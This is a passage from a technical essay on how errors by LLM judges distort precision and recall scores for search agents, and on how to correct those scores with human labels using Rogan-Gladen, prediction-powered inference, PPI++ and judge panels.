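| B | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Third agent, with a perfect list | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The perfect agent is scored as missing a quarter of the items because the pool includes 16 wrong entries from the other two agents. The five correct items that the judge rejected aren't in the pool, so they don't lower any agent's recall, but each lowers the precision of every agent that returned it.

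### How small errors add up over a table

All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the judge's errors, because a single wrong verdict can fail a perfect table. The judges in WideSearch's human check agreed with experts on at least 97.8 percent of cells. If a judge grades each of 50 cells correctly with a probability of 0.978, independently of the others, the chance that it grades the whole table without error is

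0.978^50 = 0.33

The judge grades only about a third of 50-cell tables without error. These errors mostly lower the score, because a perfect table passes only about a third of the time. A table with one wrong cell passes less than 1 percent of the time, since the judge must accept that cell and grade the other 49 correctly. An agent that gets 20 percent of its tables entirely right would score about 7 percent.

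Errors are rarely independent, though. A judge that misunderstands what a column should contain may get every cell in it wrong, and a mistake in matching a row's key can spoil the whole row. For a table of ten rows and five columns, the result depends heavily on how the errors cluster:

| Errors occur in | Tables graded without error |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 33% |
| Whole rows | 80% |
| Whole columns | 89% |
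| Whole tables | 98% |

The judge gets 2.2 percent of cells wrong in all four cases. When the errors cluster, more tables have none but the rest have more errors each, so a user who needs one particular table can't rely on the average.

The judge's real errors probably cluster. WideSearch's English tables average about 940 cells, and if the judge erred independently on 2.2 percent of cells, its chance of grading a table that size without error would be about one in a billion. Yet the benchmark's judge marks more than a fifth of the best models' tables entirely correct. Some of those tables may be small, and some of the judge's errors may be false acceptances, which can't make a perfect table fail. But so many passes would be hard to explain if false rejections were spread evenly over all the cells.

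### Planted faults in agents' work

The sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80 are only examples. *Time to REFLECT* (Yale University and IBM, May 2026) introduced REFLECT, a benchmark that measures how well real judges spot errors in research agents' work.

The 472 test pairs, each a clean passage and a damaged version of it, come from records of research agents at work and from the agents' final reports. To make each damaged version, a language model inserted one fault into a short passage and left the rest unchanged. It might make up a finding, drop a condition from a search, cite a source that doesn't support the claim, or remove part of the answer. Two annotators checked that each damaged version contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit caused no other major problem, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

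Fourteen models acted as judges, including open models such as Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In the main test, the judge scored each version separately on several qualities, and it succeeded if the clean version got the higher average score.

| Place of the fault | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
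| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Judges were especially weak at checking evidence. Fifty-four of the tool-use pairs had a claim that the cited source didn't support or that appeared in no source. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge on these pairs, succeeded on 51.9 percent of them. GPT-5.4 identified 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent had picked the wrong tool, but only 37.0 percent of the unsupported claims. In the final reports, no judge did better than 51.8 percent on bad citations, missing evidence and made-up facts.

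Reports that left out part of the answer or drifted off the subject were even harder to judge, and the best result was 43.1 percent. A completeness score is supposed to detect such omissions.

These percentages are lower than guessing would give because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that reads a long record and gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often give both versions the same scores. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, where guessing would have got about half right, so nearly all of its failures must have been ties.

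REFLECT's success rates aren't sensitivity or specificity either, so they can't be used in the error formula. They measure how often the judge ranks a clean version above a damaged one, which is a different task from accepting or rejecting an item. A judge that gave every clean report 4.1 and every damaged one 4.0 would have a perfect success rate. With a pass mark of 3.5, it would also accept every damaged report, so its specificity would be zero.

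The benchmark is more useful for comparing ways of judging. When judges scored a single step or passage instead of the whole record or report, they did much better:

| Judge | Reasoning, whole record | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Part of this gain is unsurprising, since a judge that sees only the edited passage doesn't have to find it. Still, the gain supports the usual practice of grading completeness one item at a time. Showing the judge both versions side by side and having it reason first gave the best results, but cost more. Side-by-side comparison isn't possible for an ordinary answer, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

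The newest judges in the test date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The faults were also subtle by design, so the failure rates may not apply to the cruder errors that agents make on their own.

### When error rates differ between agents

So far we have assumed that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent. If they differ between agents, even reported precision can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a rival of agent A has a true precision of 0.70, but its entries sound more convincing, so the judge accepts 95 percent of its correct items and 35 percent of its wrong ones. Its reported precision is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.77, which puts it ahead of agent A's 0.725.

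Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about companies that use a judge to decide whether a change improves their product. The judge's errors only rescale the measured difference between the old and new versions if it is equally accurate on both, but they can reverse the sign of that difference if it isn't. Adding more test tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

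Fiedler found such a reversal in practice. The judges graded two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true scores were known from the answer key. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

| Subject | True lead | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
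| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In biology, both judges scored the weaker model well above the stronger one. On a separate sample of questions with known answers, Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen 2.5's correct responses but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. The two nearly exact results, in law and engineering, were luck, because the judge had misjudged both models by similar amounts and the errors cancelled.

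The judges saw only the reasoning, so a model that reached the right answer with sketchy reasoning would have lost credit. This may explain the difference in biology, though Fiedler doesn't test it. A judge that can look up a trial's start date has an easier task, and its error rates may differ less between agents.

A grader can score well overall and still make far more errors on some kinds of prompt than on others. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic grader that flagged unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. The models that wrote the answers received six kinds of prompt, some of which pressed them to answer. The grader's F1 was 0.916 over 288 responses, but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6 percent for one kind of prompt to 33.3 percent for another.

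With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance. A larger test on 300 matched cases was more conclusive. Under one form of pressure, the grader's labels showed a 9.3-point rise in unsupported claims, while the reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from none. The reference labels came from another language model instead of people, so the test measures disagreement between two automatic graders. Crayton compared prompts rather than agents, but the same calculation applies to both.

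### A judge from the same family

One reason error rates might differ is that the judge and the agent come from the same model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the evidence closest to completeness grading, because its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts that a program could check. Twelve models graded one another's work, and the researchers compared how often each judge passed its own failures with how often it passed failures by unrelated models.

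When judges had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, eight of the twelve were significantly more lenient with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts, so its large ratio probably reflects a small number of errors. On simple instructions such as "no commas", all but one judge were also more lenient with themselves on average, but the effect was clear for only two.

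This can happen without favouritism, because a model that overlooks a bug when it writes a program will probably overlook it again as the judge. Similarly, if agent A confused the 2023 trial's posting date with its start date when making its list, a judge built on the same model may well do so too. The judge would then wrongly accept the agent's mistake.

Judges also favor responses from their own model family in comparisons without a clear right answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families choose between pairs of responses. The responses from a judge's own family came from a larger or smaller model, never from the judge itself. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge. Adjusting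 for this reduced the effect by 61 percent, so the judges may prefer familiar wording.

If so, hiding which model wrote each answer shouldn't help much. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that this removed only about 8 percent of the judges' preference for their own answers.

Other results point the other way:

- In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, judges seemed to favour their own family until the researchers accounted for the type of error.
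- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in answers from three models in several languages.
- In Fiedler's test, the Gemma judge was harsher on the Gemma model than on Qwen.
- Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own medical answers than with those of unrelated models.

Same-family preference therefore seems real for some judges and absent or reversed for others. None of these experiments had a judge check list entries on the web, where finding a page with the start date should make the judge's preference less likely to affect the grade. Choosing a judge from outside the families under test is an easy precaution. When that isn't possible, a panel can help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the preference but didn't remove it.

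### Style, obscurity and language

Agents also differ in how much they write about each item, and a judge that has to confirm every detail gives lower scores to agents that include more of them. If the judge accepts each true detail with a probability of 0.965, it accepts a correct entry with three details 90 percent of the time and one with five details 84 percent.

Obscure items could cause a more serious bias, because a judge's search is most likely to miss them. Suppose there are 50 trials to find, and the judge accepts 95 percent of well-known trials and 60 percent of obscure ones. One agent returns 30 well-known trials, for a true recall of 0.60. Another returns the same 30 plus ten obscure ones, for a true recall of 0.80. The judge accepts about 28.5 items from the first agent and 34.5 from the second, so their measured recalls are 0.57 and 0.69. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12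 because the better agent gets no credit for four of the ten obscure trials, which were the hardest part of the task.

These rates are made up, and there seem to be no direct measurements for obscure list items. But the mechanism is plausible, because Pavlíček and colleagues' judge became much less accurate when it had to find its own evidence in a large collection.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' choices between chatbot responses with those of human voters. The judges' rankings matched the human ones about as well for English conversations as for other languages. This is mildly reassuring, but the judges weren't searching for evidence, and the result combines many languages, so it could hide a problem in any one of them. A judge that searches mainly in English may still reject a correct item whose only source is Korean, which would lower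 scores most for agents that search local sources.

### Does one judge for everyone make comparisons fair?

Researchers often argue that a judge's errors don't matter for comparisons as long as every system has the same judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument carefully in *Fetch-then-Explore*. They compared a way for search agents to save web pages as files and return to them later with four other ways of handling pages, using three agent models and two benchmarks, including WideSearch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge throughout.

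Liu and colleagues compare methods only within the same agent model, and argue that a uniform judge bias "cannot manufacture or erase" differences between the methods. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the three agent models. They acknowledge this, but argue that any self-preference would affect all five methods equally.

The design does prevent any method from benefiting from a more lenient judge, and any general preference for DeepSeek's output mostly cancels out when every method runs on DeepSeek. If "uniform bias" means that the judge adds the same number of points to every score, the claim is true by definition.

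A judge with the same error rates for every agent can still bias their scores by different amounts. The example judge lowered agent A's precision by 2.5 points and raised agent B's by 11, which narrowed the gap between them. Narrowing like this could make a small real difference impossible to distinguish from noise. The judge also reversed the F1 ranking of agent B and the cautious agent with 20 correct items. WideSearch's matching makes such a reversal much less likely, but it doesn't do the same for the narrowing.

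The judge's error rates may also differ between methods. In one of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, the agent reads a summary of each page, while in others it reads the original text. An agent that copies a name from the original may match the reference more closely than one that has seen only a paraphrase, so the judge could make more false rejections for the method that uses summaries. Self-preference could also vary with how much text the agent copies, if familiar wording explains part of it.

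Whether this matters depends on the size of the gap. On WideSearch, the new method's row F1 compares with that of its closest competitor as follows:

| Agent model | New method | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.3 | 35.5 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39.1 | 38.8 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.4 | 51.5 | −0.1 |

A row fails if the judge rejects any of its cells. If rows have five cells and the judge accepts 1 percent fewer correct cells for one method than for another, the first method loses almost 5 percent of its correct rows. At a row F1 of 39, that loss is nearly two points, which is larger than any difference in the table. Liu and colleagues sensibly claim only that their method "generally matches or exceeds" the others on WideSearch. Agents that read only search excerpts scored 9 to 12 points lower than the new method, and differences in the judge's error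 rate between methods are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Han and Kim tested the argument more directly by having five judges grade the same 4,000 pairs of responses from nine chatbots, with the same prompt. If a uniformly applied judge couldn't create differences, all five should have ranked the chatbots alike, apart from chance. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking matches the one from human votes. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

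| Judge | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 |

With only nine chatbots, random errors could produce a fairly wide range of rankings, but they can't easily explain GPT-6 Luna's results. Voters clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 of the pairings. GPT-6 Luna's preference was statistically significant in 14 of these, and it picked the wrong chatbot in seven. It strongly favoured Anthropic's models, even though it is an OpenAI model.

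These were matters of taste, on which a judge may reasonably differ from voters, so judges that check facts should disagree less. Still, the five judges produced different winners even though each applied the same procedure to every chatbot.

Repeating the comparison with another company's judge is a weak check. Han and Kim found that it filtered out most of GPT-6 Luna's wrong conclusions, but left only eight of the 23 pairings with any conclusion. It didn't help with the two best judges, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. Judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdicts on medical answers 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the baseline of 27.5 percent.

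## Correcting the scores with human labels

Judges share many of their mistakes, so comparing one judge with another won't show how often either is wrong. People have to label some of the items. From their labels, one can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then use both to estimate the true score from the reported score.

### Drawing the calibration set

A calibration set should include items from every agent, because the judge's error rates can differ between agents. It should also include items that the judge rejected, because people who check only accepted items will find no false rejections.

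When the agents are good, the judge rejects few items, so it helps to label a larger share of the rejected items than of the accepted ones. The labels then need weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose agent A returns 1,000 items over many tasks, with a true precision of 0.75. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 725 of them and rejects 275. People then label 100 accepted and 100 rejected items.

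| Judge's verdict | Correct | Wrong | Items that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 93 | 7 | 7.25 |
| Rejected | 27 | 73 | 2.75 |

If every label counts equally, the sensitivity is 93/120, or 0.78, and the specificity is 73/80, or 0.91. With the weights, they are 0.90 and 0.80. Leaving out the weights would be a serious mistake, because the correction described below would then put agent A's precision at 0.93.

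*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) provides an example of how labelling can go wrong. Ravikumar tested a judge that decided whether the films, toys and local businesses that language models recommended were in a given catalogue. An annotator picked the matching catalogue entry, if any, from a short list of candidates. In the first round, the program under test supplied the candidates. When it missed the right entry, the annotator couldn't see that entry either, so the program seemed never to miss anything. Ravikumar discarded those labels and took the candidates from a separate index.

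People who label agent A's trials will have the same problem if they see only the pages that the judge opened. They need to search for themselves, preferably in the registry or with a different search engine.

Human labelers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who review a model's proposed decision tend to agree with it even when it is wrong. Ravikumar's form showed the verdict. A second pass over 59 items with the verdict hidden gave the same label 94.9 percent of the time, but the candidate lists had also changed, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of hiding the verdict.

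Two people can label each item separately and compare sources where they differ, and a third can decide if they still disagree. Some disagreements will be about the task itself, such as when a trial counts as having begun. Once the team settles on a rule, it needs to recheck the earlier labels against it and give the judge the same rule.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Researchers often summarise a check like this as the percentage of items on which the judge and the people agree. When nearly all items are correct, almost any judge will score well. Suppose 95 of 100 items are correct. A judge that accepts everything agrees with people on 95 percent of them, although it can't detect errors. A careful judge that accepts 93 of the correct items and rejects four of the five wrong ones agrees on 97 percent.

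Cohen's kappa separates these two judges:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would agree if each kept their overall share of "correct" verdicts but assigned them to items at random. For the judge that accepts everything, it is 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the careful judge, it is 0.896, and kappa is 0.71.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report very high raw agreement between people and their LLM judge, but warn readers not to rely on it. The judge, GPT-4o, split responses into claims and checked each one on the web. Three people then reviewed its verdicts on the claims in 100 responses and agreed with 99.7, 99.9 and 92.1 percent of them. The first two people's few disagreements with the judge matched the third's about as often as chance would predict. The researchers therefore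 call this a limited check, not evidence that the judge is nearly perfect. The reviewers could also see the verdicts they were rating, which may have raised agreement further.

Human annotators don't always agree with each other either. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators scored each of 1,994 answers, after a pilot in which they had to reach 80 percent accuracy. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80, so a judge with a kappa near 0.80 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

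But kappa doesn't show how far a score is off, or in which direction. The example judge has a kappa of 0.68 on agent A's items and 0.63 on agent B's, yet its precision estimate is 2.5 points too low for agent A and 11 points too high for agent B. In Ravikumar's data, one matching rule had a kappa of 0.51 and overstated the share of items in the catalogue by 14 points, while another had a higher kappa, 0.56, and understated it by 22. Correcting a score requires the two error rates, which neither kappa nor an agreement figure like OpenAI's 75 percent provides.

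### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The formula for reported precision can be solved for the true precision P:

P = (reported precision + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test with known error rates gives a distorted count of how many people have a disease. The correction gives the true values for both agents, (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.75 for agent A and (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30 for agent B.

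Multiplying the corrected precision by the number of returned items gives the number of correct items, and dividing that by the number of items to find gives the corrected recall. Agent A's single-task answer has 0.75 × 40 = 30 correct items and agent B's has 0.30 × 100 = 30. With 50 items to find, each agent has a recall of 0.60. Agent B's reported recall before the correction was 0.82.

Some judges instead go through the reference list and mark each item as found or missing. The formula then applies directly to the share marked as found, but the human labelers must label reference items, because the judge's error rates may be different on this task.

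### Why an incomplete list stays incomplete

These corrections require the total of 50, which people can't learn from labels on returned items. In the earlier pooling example, agents A and B found the same 30 correct items, and the judge's pool of 43 items included 16 wrong entries. Suppose people now correct all the judge's verdicts.

| | Agent A's recall | Agent B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
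| Against the judge's pool of 43 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Against the corrected pool of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The labels remove agent B's undeserved lead but make both scores less accurate, because the 16 wrong entries had offset most of the error caused by the 20 correct items that nobody found.

People can roughly estimate the gap by doing a few tasks from scratch. If they find 20 qualifying items and the reference list includes 16 of them, the list probably contains about 80 percent of what exists, and a measured recall of 0.75 would become 0.60. This assumes that people are equally likely to find listed and unlisted items. But some items are easy for everyone to find, so the list is probably less complete than this estimate suggests.

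### How many labels it takes

The corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of items and because people labelled only some of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both sources of uncertainty in one confidence interval. Without its small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − P)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + P² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)

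Here R is the reported precision on n items, P is the corrected precision, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. People labelled m₁ correct items and m₀ wrong ones. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

For agent A's 1,000 items, with 100 labels on correct items and 100 on wrong ones, the result is 0.75 ± 0.079. An uncorrected interval, which ignores the judge's errors, is much narrower but can miss the true value. If agent B also returned 1,000 items, its uncorrected interval would run from 0.38 to 0.44, although its true precision is 0.30. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while corrected ones did about 95 percent of the time.

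They also work out how to divide the labels between correct and wrong items:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/R − 1) × √[ (1 − sp) / (1 − se) ]

The rule requires rough error rates, so the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong items and then allocates the remaining labels. For agent A, it puts 130 of the 200 labels on correct items and 70 on wrong ones, which narrows the interval from ±0.079 to ±0.076. The split matters much less here than the number of labels, and a simple random sample of agent A's items, with about 150 correct and 50 wrong, would do just as well.

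In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. This case is unusually easy because the corrected score is exactly zero and the interval is cut off there. For Agent A, an interval 0.1 wide would require about 380 equally split labels, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of items.

The formula also treats the items as independent. Items from one task often depend on the same page or the same misreading, so repeatedly resampling whole tasks and recalculating the score each time gives a safer interval.

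A judge can also be too inaccurate for this correction to be worthwhile. If people label a random sample of 200 of agent A's items and ignore the judge, they get 0.75 ± 0.060, which is more precise than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat the same number of human labels alone only if both rates are above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot responses, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

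### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually gets more out of the same labels. It averages the judge's verdicts on all the items, then adds the average error measured on the labelled ones:

corrected score = mean verdict on all items + mean of (human label − verdict) on labelled items

A correct item counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of agent A's items and find 150 correct, while the judge accepts 145 of the same 200. The judge's score of 0.725 is too low by 5/200, so the corrected score is 0.725 + 0.025 = 0.75. In a random sample of 200 of agent B's items, people find 60 correct and the judge accepts 82. The judge's score of 0.41 is too high by 22/200, so the corrected score is 0.41 − 0.11 = 0.30.

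A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get. It starts from the average human label and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled items and its average on the labelled ones. For a poor judge the multiple is close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the average human label. The table compares the methods for agent A, with 200 labelled items and another 1,000 that only the judge has graded.

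| Method | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.076 |
| Human labels only | ±0.060 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.056 |
| PPI++ | ±0.047 |

With PPI++, the judge adds as much information as about 125 extra human labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for large samples, Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference when both use a random sample of the same agent's items. They also show that no standard method is more precise than a well-tuned PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. Using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, they estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena. The 90 percent intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is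 too wide to be useful.

Even the best of these intervals is weak evidence that the judges help. Labeling a tenth of the comparisons yields only 41 to 49 labels, and that many labels without a judge would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the judge was little better than chance.

Other results also suggest modest gains. In a test from *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge's score was about 13 points off, but the corrected intervals were still reliable and were 16 to 20 percent narrower than with human labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found only a small improvement when judges rated tasks from people's jobs. It also points out that an average error near zero doesn't prove that a judge is good, because always giving the average human rating would achieve the same.

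*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that draws a random sample for people to label, checks whether the labelled part looks representative, and corrects average scores and differences between systems. The correction needs at least 50 items.

Rogan-Gladen still has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. It can use human labels of another agent's answers if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Agent A's labels give the correct sensitivity and specificity for agent B, and therefore the correct precision of 0.30. Prediction-powered inference would add agent A's mean error of +0.025 to agent B's 0.41 and get 0.435.

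### When one calibration set serves several agents

Reusing labels in this way saves work for every new agent, but it can make a comparison worse. In an earlier example, a rival of agent A had a true precision of 0.70, but the judge graded it more leniently and gave it 0.77. Correcting that score with agent A's error rates gives (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.81. This increases the rival's lead over agent A from 4.5 points to 6, although the rival is truly 5 points behind. Using the rival's own error rates gives its true precision, 0.70.

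Fiedler derives the size of this error:

bias = [ P × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − P) × (difference in specificity) ] / J

Each difference is the agent's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J is the borrowed sensitivity + specificity − 1. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. A one-point error in the reported score becomes 1.4 points after correction when J is 0.70, and 11 points when J is 0.09, the lowest value in Fiedler's tests.

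Both problems appeared when Mistral Large judged the biology answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The calibration set had 239 questions, a third of the total.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 | Points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen 2.5's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
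| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the scores with a shared calibration set greatly increased the wrong model's lead, and the interval for the difference still excluded zero. Using separate calibration sets removed most of that bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, with the same total number of labels as the shared set, put the right model ahead. However, its estimate of the lead was three times the true value, which fell outside its interval.

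Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between agents before sharing labels. Sharing them can still give a wrong result when the difference isn't statistically significant. In mathematics, J for the same judge didn't differ significantly between the models, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points, when the models were practically tied.

### Corrected scores below zero and above one

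With few labels, the Rogan-Gladen formula can produce impossible values. In Ravikumar's study, the judge marked between 0.6 and 2.7 percent of each of four models' film recommendations as missing from the catalogue. After correction, three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar blames the calibration set, which had only three films from outside the catalogue. Even if the judge got all three right, the true rate at which it recognises such films could be as low as about 30 percent.

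The published figures suggest another cause, since they imply that the set also had 40 films from inside the catalogue and that the judge wrongly rejected one of them. That single error gives a false rejection rate of 2.5 percent. Three of the four reported rates are lower than this, so subtracting it makes them negative. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. The correction can also easily push a nearly perfect agent's precision above 1.

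In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 1, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 1. More labels probably wouldn't have helped, because the formula is meant for the share of items that a judge accepts, and the scores appear to be the judges' own accuracies.

A small calibration set can also leave a comparison undecided even when the corrected values are possible. Crayton used 48 labelled responses for each of two kinds of prompt to correct the difference in their rates of unsupported claims. The interval for that difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so either kind could have had the higher rate. Truncating impossible values at 0 or 1 hides this kind of uncertainty, so it is better to publish the interval and make a weaker claim.

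### What a panel of judges can repair

People often propose a panel of judges that vote as a cheaper substitute for human labels. Voting can reduce the effect of a judge's preference for its own model family, and it removes errors that only one or two members make, but not errors that most members share.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel has about as much information as

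k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which decided whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy and similar methods recovered at most 11 percent of what the panel lost through shared errors.

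Human annotators also disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so agreement on a trial's start date should be more reliable than it was in that study. But using stronger judges doesn't make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3 percent of the pairs.

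Hossain and colleagues also show that counting each vote as a separate observation produces statistically significant results too often. Ten votes on one of agent A's trials are evidence about only one trial. In repeated comparisons with ten judges and 100 pairs, counting votes gave a significant result 79 percent of the time, while counting pairs gave one 52 percent of the time.

The sensitivity and specificity of a panel's majority verdict have to be estimated from human labels, just as they are for a single judge. Disagreements within the panel help identify borderline items, but people also need to label a sample of the unanimous verdicts to find errors that all the judges share.

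### What to publish

A reader can recompute and correct the scores if a report includes:

- for each agent and task, how many items the agent returned and how many the judge accepted, rejected or marked "not found"
- the reference list, how its builders made it, and the rules for matching and duplicates
- the judge's exact model name, prompt and settings, and its verdicts with their quotations and page snapshots
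- for each agent, how many correct and wrong items in the calibration set the judge accepted and rejected, with the sampling weights and the labellers' agreement before they settled their differences
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with intervals
- the uncorrected and corrected scores side by side, with the correction method, the intervals, and whether any agents shared a calibration set
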